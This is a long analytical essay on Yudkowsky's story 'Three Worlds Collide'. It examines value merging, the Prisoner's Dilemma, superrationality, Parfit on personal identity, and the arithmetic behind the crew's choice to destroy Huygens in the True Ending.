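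The commenter who complained about the jokes also asked why the Superhappies, who can evidently rewrite their own morality, don't change themselves to accept human suffering. The Superhappies would probably answer that the children would still be hurting. Tomasik quotes a similar point about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he cares now about the people he would kill.

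But the question exposes a gap in the idea of merging values. Harsanyi's sum takes everyone's desires as given. If we can change those desires, we can get a perfect score without improving anything, by making all three species delighted with whatever is already happening. To rule this out, we have to judge the deal by the desires each side had before it. The converted humans will no doubt be glad that Akon agreed, but their gladness can't show that the terms were fair, because the Superhappies would have caused it.

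### The species that said no

The Lady 3rd expects the Babyeaters to reject her plan, and intends to impose it if they do. After Akon accepts, she asks him whether humans are allied with the Babyeater ship. When he says they aren't, her ship destroys it, and she explains that she owed its crew nothing and had promised them nothing. One reader argued that the Babyeaters' refusal proves the plan isn't symmetrical, since fair-minded Babyeaters would never have proposed it if they had been the stronger side. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the Superhappies saw the refusal itself as a betrayal, because they had already offered to cooperate. That explains their actions, but it also means the Babyeaters were never free to refuse.

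Few readers would want the Superhappies to accept a refusal here, though. Tomasik discusses a farmer, Joe, who believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. By Joe's own standards, even a rational argument against slavery technically harms him. Yet any compromise that weighted people's values by their power would be more than 99 per cent against slavery, and Tomasik suggests that Joe might do well to accept a couple of shirts in exchange for letting people persuade him.

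The conclusion seems right, but it shouldn't depend on how few allies Joe has, since in 1750 he would have had plenty. The trouble with his position is that it ignores the interests of slaves, which a fair sum would have included from the start.

The Lady 3rd's plan similarly leaves out the Babyeaters' children. She proposes combining the utility functions of three species as though each species wanted one thing, but only the surviving adults can speak for the Babyeaters. Perhaps ninety-nine in every hundred Babyeaters are children who die in the winnowing. If we counted their wishes, they would outvote the adults even without the humans or Superhappies. Stopping the adults is therefore easier to defend as a rescue of the children than as a compromise between species.

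A rescue also changes who owes compensation to whom. When Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s, it set aside £20 million to compensate the slave owners and gave the slaves nothing. Parliament may have needed the owners' cooperation, but hardly anyone now thinks they deserved the money. The Superhappies want to compensate the Babyeater adults by having two other species eat infants, even though those adults rejected the deal.

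The Lady 3rd could say that human children also need rescuing and that Akon cannot speak for them either. But most human children grow up and can then say whether they would rather have had a painless childhood. Many might agree with her, and she could offer them the change. Instead, she treats humanity as a single bargainer, so people who want the change and people who don't must all do the same thing.

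### Meeting the next species

Some readers worried about the Superhappies instead. One asked what would happen to them if they kept meeting species that pulled their values in the same direction, and another wondered how long they would stay super happy. The answer depends on how much weight each species gets. If the Superhappies merged half and half with each newcomer, half of their original values would remain after the first meeting, a quarter after the second, and less than a tenth of 1 per cent after the tenth, while the latest arrival would always have half. If every species kept an equal share, the Superhappies would still count for one eleventh after ten meetings.

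Giving each species an equal share would reward any species that could pass for several. One reader proposed splitting humanity into isolated groups, so that the Superhappies would have to find each group and compromise fairly with it, and the result would become more human each time. Counting individuals instead would reward whoever breeds fastest. The Superhappies' ship can already divide every thirty-five hours, so humans would soon count for almost nothing.

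Dilution matters less when values can combine, since a Superhappy can learn to joke without enjoying anything else less. It matters more when a new species brings a demand, such as eating infants, that every later member of the merged civilisation has to meet. Akon thinks he is agreeing to one set of terms, but the Superhappies merge with every species they meet, so he is also agreeing to the terms of species nobody has found yet.

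One reader thought it was a mistake in any case to want everybody to share a utility function, because later generations would enjoy a more uniform world less. Forethought offers another reason, which is that groups can trade because they want different things. For example, some might want planets to live on while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. If the three species had identical desires, they would have less to fight about but also fewer opportunities to trade.

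### Sharing decisions without sharing desires

Merging has a great advantage over an ordinary treaty because nobody has to enforce it. Tomasik worries that distant civilisations could break their agreements and destroy any inspectors who came to check. A species that has come to want the terms has no reason to cheat. But the humans can't easily confirm that the Superhappies have changed too, so they would have to rely on the Superhappies' reputation for not lying.

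Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes a way for two parties to cooperate without changing what either wants. The parties, such as rival nations or a couple buying a household robot, jointly acquire a machine that acts for both. If agreeing on what the machine should do is too hard, they may get separate machines and compete, which for nations could mean an arms race. Critch therefore wants to make such agreements easier to reach.

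He also found that adding up utilities with fixed weights can fail when the parties disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. A robot that added their utilities would always cut the cake in half, because 20 plus 20 is more than 30. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which both prefer to the 20 they would get from half a cake. The robot can do this by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the cake's actual colour. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's and she gets all of it.

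Akon and the Lady 3rd also disagree about a fact. He expects converted humans to be something less than human, while she expects the change to improve their lives without destroying anything they value. The two sides could let the terms depend on who turns out to be right, for example by converting some volunteers first. Both expect the volunteers to be happy, so they would need to agree beforehand on a different test, such as whether the volunteers still write stories that unconverted people love. If the volunteers passed, more humans would convert, and if they failed, the Superhappies would ask for less.

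The Lady 3rd would never accept a delay that cost Babyeater children their lives, but a delay in changing humanity need not do that. She tells Akon that her people will deal with the Babyeaters before they change humanity, and that it may take several weeks.

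## What does the story say about cooperating with those whose values you reject?

Akon doesn't try to bargain for better terms. He thinks the Superhappies have already cooperated and that he has to decide whether to cooperate in return. He reasoned the same way when he refused to fire on the Babyeaters, telling his officers that he had never understood the Prisoner's Dilemma until that day and that they were facing the "true" version of it. Yudkowsky introduced that idea five months before the story, in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (September 2008).

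### The prisoner and the paperclips

In the usual version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, police hold two criminals in separate cells, and each faces a year in prison. A criminal who testifies takes a year off his own sentence and adds two years to his partner's. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does. But if both testify, each serves two years, one more than if both had kept silent.

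Yudkowsky called this version fake because it asks us to pretend that we don't care about the partner. Most of us would feel bad about going free while he served three years, so we may prefer that both keep silent. One commenter worked out how much difference this makes, using a common scoring in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If you both care half as much about each other as about yourselves, the defector would have to win $10 and the cooperator lose $5 to produce those scores. If you each care equally about both of you, the dilemma can't arise, because you rank every outcome the same way.

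Yudkowsky therefore replaced the partner with a machine from another universe. The machine wants only to increase the number of paperclips there. Four billion humans have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that the machine wants to make into paperclips. Humans and the machine must work together to produce it. Each side then has one chance to seize some extra, but doing so destroys part of the supply. They have never met before and never will again.

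| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The machine feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips and no hurt if we betray it. Letting a billion people die for two paperclips seems outrageous, so we want to defect even if the machine cooperates. But if both sides defect, a billion more people die than if both cooperate.

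A commenter who taught game theory objected that the numbers in payoff tables are already supposed to include everything a player cares about, and that good teachers say so. Yudkowsky replied that telling students this works about as well as telling a jury to ignore hindsight. Other commenters assumed he was recommending defection, and he answered, "I didn't say I would defect."

### Cooperating in a single round

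People who play the game repeatedly have an obvious reason to cooperate, since a player who defects in one round may suffer for it in a later one. A reason is much harder to find when they play only once.

Hofstadter (1985), a cognitive scientist, described trying this on twenty friends. He asked each to send him one letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, as their move against all nineteen others, and Scientific American would pay the winnings. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator would get $5 and leave the other with nothing. Hofstadter hoped his friends would realise that the same reasoning was open to all of them and would lead them all to the same letter, so that they were choosing between $57 each and $19 each. Instead, fourteen defected and won $43 each, while the six cooperators won $15 each.

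Superrationality was Hofstadter's name for the reasoning he had hoped for. Oesterheld writes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that some decision theorists think we should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because this makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too.

In the paperclip case, we can work out how closely the machine's choice must be linked to ours for cooperating to save more lives. Suppose the machine cooperates with probability p if we cooperate and q if we defect. Cooperating then saves 2p billion lives on average and defecting saves 1 + 2q billion, so cooperating is better only if p − q is more than one half. If the machine's choice has nothing to do with ours, p equals q and defecting saves a billion more people. If the machine is certain to choose as we do, cooperating saves two billion and defecting saves one.

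The two sides can have this link even though they want different things. Both could be following the same rule, such as getting as much as possible of what they want while allowing for the other's reasoning. The machine would then cooperate to get more paperclips, not out of kindness.

Many philosophers reject this argument because our choice doesn't cause the machine's. Whatever it does, we save a billion more people by defecting. On their view, cooperating to make the machine's cooperation more likely is like staying away from the doctor to make illness less likely. Yudkowsky answers that two minds running the same reasoning are more like two identical calculators working out 7 × 8. Neither affects the other, but if both work correctly, one can't show 54 while the other shows 56. He developed timeless decision theory, under which you should choose as though you were settling the output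 of every process that reasons as you do.

Rationality alone may not ensure that both players make the same choice. One commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* argued that two rational players must choose alike, so both should cooperate. Another replied that this assumes rational players can cooperate, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If we cooperate and the machine defects, it gets three paperclips, which is hardly a mistake on its part. The second commenter seems to be right. We need some evidence about how this particular opponent thinks, and we have less of it for aliens than Hofstadter had for his friends.

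### Sparing the Babyeaters

Akon has an advantage over the players in these examples because he knows what the other side has done. The Lord Pilot thinks the Babyeaters' restraint proves nothing, since the humans could break any shield they put up. Akon replies that the Babyeaters could have fired and then fled, hoping no other human ship would follow them home. They had their whole species at stake against a single ship.

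The Babyeaters are worse than the paperclip machine in that the humans in the story are horrified by what they want, whereas we don't care about paperclips. Suppose we thought each paperclip was as bad as k billion deaths. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 2 − 2k billion lives and mutual defection 1 − k billion, so cooperation would be better only if k were less than 1. If k were greater than 1, there would be no dilemma, and we should fight.

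The Lord Pilot and the Lady Sensory seem to think they are in this second situation. He points out that the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children each year as they have adults, and he thinks a war that ended the killing would be better than any peace that allowed it. Akon also counts what a war would do to two civilisations that have been at peace for centuries, so he and the Pilot disagree mainly about the payoffs. "Do we want to live in a universe of cooperation or defection?" is a good question only if a universe of cooperation would be better for the people you care about, and the Babyeater children might well think it would not be.

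Akon's decision is still the clearest case of cooperation in the story. He has the stronger ship and hates what the other side does, but he returns their restraint. He may not be relying on correlated decisions. The Xenopsychologist says the Babyeaters' sense of honour would stop them from firing until the humans broke their norms. If so, they would have held their fire whatever they expected of Akon, and he could have exploited them.

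### The attack on the Babyeater ship

The Lady 3rd asks Akon why he hasn't disabled the Babyeater ship, since his purpose now opposes theirs. He answers that the Babyeaters did not disable his ship. "You are symmetrists, then", she replies, apparently meaning people who return the treatment they receive.

This seems to be why she asks Akon, before destroying the Babyeater ship, whether the ship's restraint has made him its ally. He says no before he understands why she is asking, and the Confessor shouts too late to stop him.

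She adds that the attack will make it easier to sweep through the Babyeaters' territory and save their children. Her defence that she had promised them nothing suggests she thinks obligations come only from agreements, and the Babyeaters had turned down the one she offered. Akon thinks being spared can also create an obligation. By his standard the Superhappies defected, because the Babyeaters had not fired on them either, and had even sent them the data from which they learned English.

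The Lady 3rd's actions were also close to the Lord Pilot's plan for a surprise attack and invasion, which Akon had refused to carry out. She has a better idea of what to do with the children afterwards, and her people have the power to do it, but neither fact makes the attack cooperative.

One reader asked what we would think if the roles were reversed, and powerful Babyeaters offered a one-sided compromise, then blew up a primitive Superhappy ship for refusing it. Hardly anyone would call that cooperation. The reader concluded that the humans should cooperate with the weaker Babyeaters, who had cooperated, and defect against the stronger Superhappies, who had not.

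The difference in power also explains why the Prisoner's Dilemma gave the Lady 3rd little reason to hold back. In the dilemma, each side can make things worse for the other, so both gain by avoiding a fight. But the Babyeater ship was no threat to hers. If she expected to win easily, she preferred fighting to peace, however closely their reasoning correlated with hers.

The Babyeaters know how to destroy stars, so they could still have cut themselves off if they had known she was coming. She asks Akon whether he will warn them, and he truthfully says that he won't. This is hard to reconcile with his reason for sparing them. He may be right to put the children first, but letting her launch a surprise attack on the people who spared him is closer to defection than anything else he does.

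### One man's answer

The Lady 3rd uses the idea of correlated decisions to forecast other humans' choices from Akon's. Hofstadter wanted each friend to think, "If I cooperate, people like me will cooperate." The Lady 3rd similarly thinks that if Akon accepts, people like him will accept.

This fails if the outcome depends on someone unlike Akon. The Confessor had already told her he was too old to lead, so she had good reason to think him unusual, but apparently none to think he would take command.

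One reader was more impressed by the Lady 3rd's forecasting. She had said that her talks with the Babyeaters failed "as predicted", and the reader thought that if she could predict humans as well, the crew faced something like Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A nearly perfect predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more, but people who take only the closed box end up much richer. Likewise, if the Lady 3rd could foresee a betrayal, she would never let a treacherous crew go home.

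Akon reasons that species who can't cooperate would have blown up their own stars, so anyone you meet in space must understand the Prisoner's Dilemma. But from the fact that a species has not destroyed itself, we can infer little about how it treats strangers. The Superhappies refute the more hopeful view, that such species would also cooperate with strangers, when they fire on a ship that had not attacked them, shortly before or after Akon makes his argument.

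Akon means to cooperate by accepting, but the game may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the humans can cut the link, they may prefer no deal to the merger, as the bargaining figures suggested, so mutual cooperation would not be the better outcome for them. And if, as Akon suspects, the Superhappies would have offered the same terms from a weaker position, their offer does not depend on his answer, so the argument from correlated decisions gives him no reason to accept. He can still accept because he thinks it is honourable.

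### Did the Confessor defect?

In the ending that Yudkowsky called the true one, the Confessor stuns Akon and takes command. He admits that Akon was sane, but says Akon was an honest man who would have kept his word. The ship returns to Huygens, the inhabited human system it came from, and blows up the star there instead of the one at the nova. This stops the Superhappies from reaching the rest of humanity but still lets them reach the Babyeaters and save their children.

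The Lord Pilot later says that the crew arranged for the Superhappies to hear "a plausible lie". Nobody had lied to them, because Akon meant what he said. Yudkowsky told readers that this tactic would defeat many methods of lie detection.

Several readers had proposed something similar before Yudkowsky published this ending. One called it a painless way to defect, since the humans knew that the Superhappies had already cooperated. Another thought a real defection would be to chase the Superhappies home and blow up their star. A third noticed that people had changed what they meant by "cooperating". When the humans were stronger, it had meant leaving the Babyeaters in peace and looking for a compromise, and now it meant submitting to the Superhappies. This reader thought the humans were pretending that the Superhappies hadn't defected first.

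One reader took the most surprising view, that deceiving the Superhappies and then destroying Huygens was the closest thing available to true cooperation. For this reader, cooperating means following whichever way of deciding leads to the best result, given how others respond to it. The deception does leave the Superhappies better off than some alternatives. If the crew had destroyed the star at the nova, the Superhappies would have lost access to the Babyeater children as well as the human ones.

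But a way of deciding should also work when the other side knows you are using it. Derek Parfit described a man stranded in the desert who promises to reward a driver for rescuing him. Once he is safe, he gains nothing by paying, but if the driver can tell that he won't pay, the driver will leave him there. The Lady 3rd let the human ship go because she believed Akon. If she had known what the Confessor would do, she would presumably have stopped it. His plan therefore worked only because she misread the crew, so by this test he defected.

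The same reader admitted that more rational players would have done better. The humans would have revealed to the Superhappies that humans could destroy Huygens, the Superhappies would have had a rule against attacking a ship for revealing such a thing, and the two sides would have negotiated terms that both preferred. That would be cooperation in a much more ordinary sense, but it would require the humans to trust a species that had just destroyed a ship whose crew said no.

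The best excuse for the Confessor is that the humans may not have been able to refuse safely. Parfit's driver is doing the stranded man a favour, whereas the Lady 3rd had told the humans that she would use force on the Babyeaters if the humans refused her terms. We don't usually blame a hostage for lying to get away. If the humans couldn't safely refuse, Akon accepted partly because of a threat, and breaking the agreement was less serious than betraying a partner who had left them free to say no.

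The explosion also ends dealings between the two species, so the Superhappies can never punish the lie. Only a link between decisions could give the crew a selfish reason to keep their word. Oesterheld thinks such links might extend to civilisations we will never meet. If the universe is large enough to contain others who reason as we do, taking their values into account makes it more likely that they take ours into account. On this view, the Confessor's choice is evidence of what desperate crews like his do elsewhere, including crews that beings like us are deciding whether to release. This gives the crew only a weak reason to be honest with the Superhappies, who hardly ever deceive anyone and so probably don't reason about lying as humans do.

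## Should the crew have destroyed the star?

The crew can consider breaking Akon's word only because the Engineer has found a way to cut the Superhappies off. Nobody can close a starline once it is open, but destroying its star makes it disappear. The only known route from the Superhappies' territory to Earth runs through the nova where the ships met and then Huygens, the colony the humans set out from. Destroying either star would cut that route.

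### How a ship can blow up a star

Alderson reactions, an invented kind of physics, power the human ships' jumps and shields. Alderson's Coupling Constant measures how strongly these reactions affect the nuclear strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Human textbooks list a value so low that a ship's drive could never disturb a star. The Babyeaters' figure, which the Engineer confirms, is ten billion times higher.

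A star shines because nuclei in its core fuse. Nuclei repel each other, so only a few get close enough to fuse at any moment. If the Babyeaters' value is right, Alderson forces make fusion easier, and fusion produces more Alderson force. The ship therefore only has to steer a little of the star's own output in a circle until each round is stronger than the last. The Engineer reports a multiplication factor of 1.05, then 1.2. At 1.05, a hundred rounds make the loop about 130 times stronger, and at 1.2, about 80 million times. In a real star, extra heat makes the core expand and cool, which slows fusion, but in the story the core at Huygens can't expand fast enough.

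Human physicists had hidden this behind a cover story in the textbooks, which said the constant was so tiny that measuring it had taken a generator the size of a small moon. Nobody had a reason to try measuring it themselves. The Confessor asks the others to imagine that the ancient Greeks could have made something like a nuclear weapon from materials lying around. A physicist who found such a recipe would not publish it, so the lack of a published recipe is poor evidence that none exists.

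Real physicists have also withheld dangerous research. In 1940 American researchers agreed to hold back their papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not learn from them. A Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed in 1942 that the papers had stopped, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. One reader thought the crew should reason in a similar way. Since physicists had buried one dangerous discovery, other researchers might have done the same, so the crew should search its archive for promising AI projects that had ended mysteriously.

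### A choice of endings

The fifth part of the story breaks off as the Lord Pilot lunges forward and the Confessor swings his stunner at somebody. Yudkowsky then offered two continuations. In one, the Confessor stuns the Pilot. Yudkowsky left the other blank and said he would publish both, but that the blank one would become the True Ending only if a reader proposed it before he posted the first one the next day.

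He took the format from visual novels, computer games that read like illustrated stories and branch with the player's choices. He explained that such a game often has a True Ending, which is what really happened, and another called Good or Normal "depending on which of the two is sadder". Several readers found the answer in time. One reasoned that if the first option was to cooperate, the blank one must be to defect, and that the right way to defect was to destroy Huygens.

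So the ending is called "True" because readers solved a puzzle. If they had failed, the ending where humanity accepts the Superhappies' terms would have been the real one. Yudkowsky may still have found that ending the sadder of the two, since he called it "Normal" and not "Good."

In the Normal Ending, Akon's acceptance stands. A Superhappy ship arrives in human space just behind the *Impossible* to offer help with urgent requests. The humans won't let it land or give it the keys to their network, so the Superhappies grow suspicious and release a swarm of small daughter ships to watch the rest of human space. The humans are hiding that people are killing themselves. A quarter of the *Impossible*'s crew do so when they learn the terms, and Akon expects the proportion on Earth to be higher. Many parents kill their children too. The government threatens those parents with confiscations, but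 this means little to people who are about to die. It has the bodies carried out in plain boxes because the Superhappies would try to prevent the suicides if they knew about them. People want to keep death as an alternative to being changed.

On the day of the change, Akon stands on a hotel balcony above Earth's crowded streets, under guard because many people want to hurt him. The Superhappies have already kept part of their side of the bargain by making their ships a shimmering crystal that both humans and Babyeaters would find beautiful. Nobody in the crowd panics. A tendril with a door comes down to him and he steps inside. On the way up he pinches his arm hard to feel pain once more, and he cries.

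In the True Ending, the Confessor stuns Akon instead and orders the ship back to Huygens. There the crew bets nearly everything it owns, through a new contract in the prediction markets, that the starline from Huygens to Earth will become impassable in 3 hours and 41 minutes and that everyone left in the system will die within another half hour. The crew chose this as the fastest way to make people believe a warning. Traders abandon their positions to get their children to a starport. Before the starline fails, the crew sends a last report to the rest of humanity, and the Lord Pilot adds his own message: "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" The star explodes on schedule and kills about fifteen billion people, including the crew.

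### Which star?

The officers destroy a different star from the one they discuss, which is easy to forget if you remember the story as a choice between surrendering and blowing up a star.

| Star destroyed | Who dies in the explosion | Can the Superhappies reach humanity? | Can they reach the Babyeater children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
| The star at the nova | The crew | No | No |
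| Huygens | The crew and about fifteen billion people | No | Yes |
| Earth's sun | Everyone who can't leave Earth | Only Huygens | Yes |

The Lord Pilot proposes the plan in the second row, which would kill very few humans. Akon talks the crew out of it by reminding them of the children. The Pilot says ten children die each year for every adult. The story doesn't give the number of adults, but even if there are only 1.5 billion, the Babyeaters kill as many children each year as there are people at Huygens. One reader calculated that, because a child's brain takes about a month to die, nearly half of all living Babyeaters are dying in their parents' stomachs at any given moment.

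Some readers would have destroyed the star at the nova anyway. One pointed out that he buys ice cream instead of saving starving children in Africa. Another asked why anyone should care about crystalline beasts when we don't alter lions to eat vegetables, even though the lions' prey is much more like us. Most people do spend money as the first reader does, but spending small sums badly doesn't justify making the same kind of choice with billions of lives.

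The option in the last row of the table was Yudkowsky's own idea. He told a reader that he first thought of blowing up Earth and that blowing up Huygens hadn't occurred to him, though he saw it was better once he considered it. Most colonies are one jump from Earth, so losing Earth's sun would isolate nearly all of them from one another. One reader thought this was an advantage, because the next hostile species could then find only one fragment of humanity at a time.

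Readers also suggested ways to spare Huygens. The cleverest was to wait at the nova until the Superhappy fleet had entered Babyeater territory, and then destroy the star. The fleet would save the children but couldn't get back to the humans, and only the crew would die. If it worked, this would be better than either of the crew's plans, and nobody aboard considers it. But it could fail if a Superhappy ship got past the crew before they destroyed the star, because the ship would then be trapped on the human side. In the Normal Ending, one follows the humans home almost at once. Superhappy ships can divide, so a single ship would probably be enough to defeat the plan.

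Another reader suggested that the Confessor threaten to destroy the star at the nova unless the Superhappies left humanity alone and repaired only the Babyeaters. This threatens what the Superhappies care about most in the negotiation, the Babyeater children. But it works only if they believe that humans would abandon the children, and the officers had just wept at the idea. A third suggestion was to follow the Superhappies one jump towards home and blow up that star, which would leave humans free to deal with the Babyeaters themselves. Humans would then still face a species they could neither tolerate nor bring themselves to exterminate.

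### Counting the dead

The True Ending seems at first to kill more people than the Normal Ending. One commenter wrote that he would refuse the Superhappies' changes if they were a gift, but couldn't see preferring the deaths of fifteen billion people. Another replied that nobody knows how many humans there are, and that if there are fifteen trillion, the deaths at Huygens might be fewer than the suicides in the Normal Ending.

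The arithmetic supports him. If a quarter of humanity killed themselves, as a quarter of the crew did, more than fifteen billion people would die in a population of more than sixty billion. Four worlds as populous as Huygens would hold sixty billion, and humans seem to have many colonies. If Akon's guess about Earth is right, the threshold is lower. These suicides do more to justify destroying Huygens than anything the crew says, though the crew never mentions them and couldn't have known how many there would be.

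Anyone who prefers the Normal Ending has to account for them. In a later discussion of *Normal Ending*, *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, a reader argued that people turn to desperate actions when they have no acceptable choices, and that a utilitarian species made a novice mistake by offering none. Another answered that the Superhappies had never been perfect at predicting human psychology and might not have expected this reaction.

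Both seem right, and the humans made the problem worse by hiding the suicides, which were the best evidence that the terms were far harsher for humans than the Superhappies supposed. A species that feels other people's pain would surely have wanted to know. It might have slowed down, or let adults who dreaded the change stay as they were. So besides destroying Huygens or letting a quarter of humanity die, humans could have gone along with Akon and still renegotiated.

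We also need to count the harm to the people who live and are converted. Suppose there are a hundred worlds like Huygens, with 1.5 trillion people in total. If we think converting someone is a tenth as bad as killing them, converting everyone is as bad as 150 billion deaths, ten times the toll at Huygens. If we think it is a thousandth as bad, it is equivalent to only 1.5 billion deaths, and the crew should have accepted conversion.

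One commenter rejected this kind of sum because he thought that doing a bad thing to two people is less than twice as bad as doing it to one, and that the total approaches a limit however many people are involved. For example, if each new victim adds half as much as the last, the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never gets past 2. On this view, converting trillions could still be less bad than killing a much smaller number. But the same discounting applies to deaths, and fifteen billion of them would also be close to a limit. He needs a reason to think that the limit for killing is higher than the limit for converting. Most people would probably agree that it is, but the disagreement is then about how bad it is to be converted, as it was with the simple sum.

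### How long would it last?

Several readers thought the crew had gained very little by destroying the star. One expected the Superhappies to find another route surprisingly soon, because they expand so fast, and said he would have accepted their terms anyway. Another suggested they might invent a way to travel without starlines. A third called humanity doomed, since the Superhappies were already ahead and the gap was growing.

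Yudkowsky replied that the network of starlines has nothing to do with distances in ordinary space. No known starline leads to a star that Earth's telescopes could see, and more than a billion starlines lead away from the sun alone, so knowing roughly where humans live is no help in finding them. The three species met only because the nova drew them to the same place. Yudkowsky also thought it wasn't clear that the Superhappies were expanding as fast as they could, and he thought humans could choose to grow much faster by using automated nannies.

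This answer is good if the Superhappies search slowly or the universe is infinite, but poor if they grow exponentially in a finite network. If the number of systems they occupied doubled every year, they could fill a billion billion in about sixty years. They also have a motive to search, since they now know that a species full of suffering children exists.

Even delaying the conversion is worth something. People in the story live for centuries, so suppose each person at Huygens had another thousand years to live. Their deaths would then mean fifteen trillion lost years of life. Suppose also that 1.5 trillion people remain. If avoiding conversion for a year is worth as much to each of them as a year of life, a ten-year delay makes up for the deaths. If it is worth only a tenth as much, the delay has to last a century. The crew's bet looks reasonable on the first valuation, unless the Superhappies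 are very quick, and doubtful on the second.

Destroying Huygens also creates a new danger, because every human now knows that a single ship can blow up a star. When the Engineer let slip that he had a secret, Akon thought that knowing it existed and came from the Babyeaters' data gave away most of it. The crew encrypts the method so that only the head of an interstellar scientific association can read it, but one reader still wondered how humanity would survive the next few months. Another said the method was just a bigger atomic bomb, and that a civilisation that had survived atomic bombs would have policies for it. He conceded that losing the sun would scatter humanity with no hope of reunion.

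### Is being changed like dying?

Akon fears becoming something that isn't quite himself, but the suicides baffle him. He asks whether being dead is a smaller change. He thinks death turns every part of a person into nothing at once, so someone who fears change should fear death most.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a theory that Akon could use. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is how a later person's mind is linked to yours, through memories, intentions, beliefs, desires and traits of character, rather than some further fact about whether that person is really you. He called two people at different times strongly connected if they share at least half as many of these links as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. Because the links come in degrees, survival can too. Parfit imagined surgeons replacing more and more of his cells and his character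 with those of Greta Garbo. He would clearly survive near the start and clearly not near the end, but he thought that no single operation in between made the difference.

By this measure the Superhappies' changes fall near the beginning of the series. A converted person would keep their memories, language, friends, skills and most of their tastes. They would lose three kinds of suffering and gain a few desires. One commenter pointed out that people change far more between the ages of five and twenty-five without anyone calling it death. Those changes are gradual, though, and children mostly grow into values that their parents and neighbours already share.

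Counting psychological links may also give too little weight to the ones that matter most. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) found that people think losing moral traits does more to make someone a different person than losing memories does. In the Normal Ending, humans stop hurting, and Akon expects that they will also regret not having eaten the bodies of the dead infants. A mother who would rather die than feel that regret knows that death is the bigger change, but she may care less about how much of her survives than about what the survivor would want.

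Parfit's own example of a Russian nobleman supports her argument. The young nobleman plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it, but knows he may lose his ideals. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. He tells her to think of that older man as someone else. When he does change his mind, she can reasonably feel that the young man she loved is no longer there to release her from the promise. Akon will likewise be glad he accepted once he has been converted, but on the balcony he hasn't agreed to be bound by that later judgment.

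None of this justifies the parents who killed their children. A child who fears injections and has no theory of pain has far fewer ideals to lose, and Akon notes that the children would be less afraid of a world without pain. On Parfit's view, a small child is only weakly connected to the adult they will become, so the Superhappies would be changing a future in which the child has little stake yet.

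### Who may choose for humanity?

Akon runs one research ship and has admitted that he can't speak for humankind. The Confessor has even less authority. The Master of Fandom reminds him that his oath and his age both forbid him to take power. The Confessor replies that he isn't steering humanity's future, only stepping in front of a bullet.

That isn't true of the people at Huygens, who are sacrificed without being asked. The President of the Huygens clearinghouse argues on their behalf that 3 hours and 41 minutes is too short to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children, while eight hours would be enough to bring ships from Earth and save everyone. Her own Confessor tells her to "shut up and multiply", Yudkowsky's slogan for acting on the numbers even when it feels monstrous. The President answers that nobody knows how close the aliens are, and that nobody has ever tested whether a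 ship can destroy a star, so the crew might only cause a flare that burns the planet and leaves the starline open. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship if she doesn't get them. Her Confessor stuns her.

She asks what a careful person would ask, though Yudkowsky's narrator says that no one could have called her thinking sane. Waiting five more hours would save nearly fifteen billion people but risk losing everyone to conversion. If there are 1.5 trillion humans and conversion is as bad as death, waiting is right when the chance that the Superhappies arrive in that time is below 1 per cent. If conversion is a tenth as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. The Lady 3rd's plan to spend weeks on the Babyeaters first makes a low chance plausible. One reader thought the crew had picked the worst moment, too late to be safe and too early to save many people.

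The hurry was justified, because the ship that follows Akon home in the Normal Ending is presumably on its way in the other ending too, and nine hours might have been too long. But the crew doesn't know this. The Confessors claim to guard sanity and leave morality alone, so the President's Confessor should not have used a stunner to settle a disagreement about risk.

The same following ship is also why nobody could put the question to a vote. Once it had sent its daughters through human space, destroying Huygens would achieve nothing. Akon's choice and the Confessor's both took the decision away from everybody else, but the Confessor's leaves the survivors with more options, because they can still abolish pain for themselves.

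A fairer test might be to ask whether people who didn't know where they lived would risk dying at Huygens to avoid certain conversion. If there are 1.5 trillion humans, each would have a 1 per cent chance of being there. The quarter of the crew who killed themselves would have taken that risk, since they accepted certain death for the same purpose, and many less desperate people might too. People who think the Superhappies are offering an improvement would refuse. This kind of imagined consent is better than nothing, but nobody at Huygens actually consented.

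### What readers preferred

According to All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions to the story is surprise that the ending in which humanity gives in isn't the one called True. The wiki bases this on an impression from discussions, not a poll, but many commenters under the True Ending said they would have taken the deal. Some added conditions, for example that nothing conscious be eaten and that losing pain have no hidden effects on the rest of the mind. One thought the crew had acted as typical humans would, sacrificing a world because they were so afraid of being altered, and he doubted that rational humans should do the same.

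In LessWrong's discussion of the All The Tropes essay, one member called the True Ending "vastly more evil" even on the most pessimistic view of what the Superhappies would do. Another complained that Yudkowsky had written a story designed to unsettle every simple idea of morality, then endorsed a choice that made no use of the analysis. He added that a friend had loved the same ending because it felt like coming back down to the ground. The best reply was that analysis may support the same choice most people would make without it. Its writer wasn't sure that it did, because Yudkowsky hadn't said enough about what converted humans would be like.

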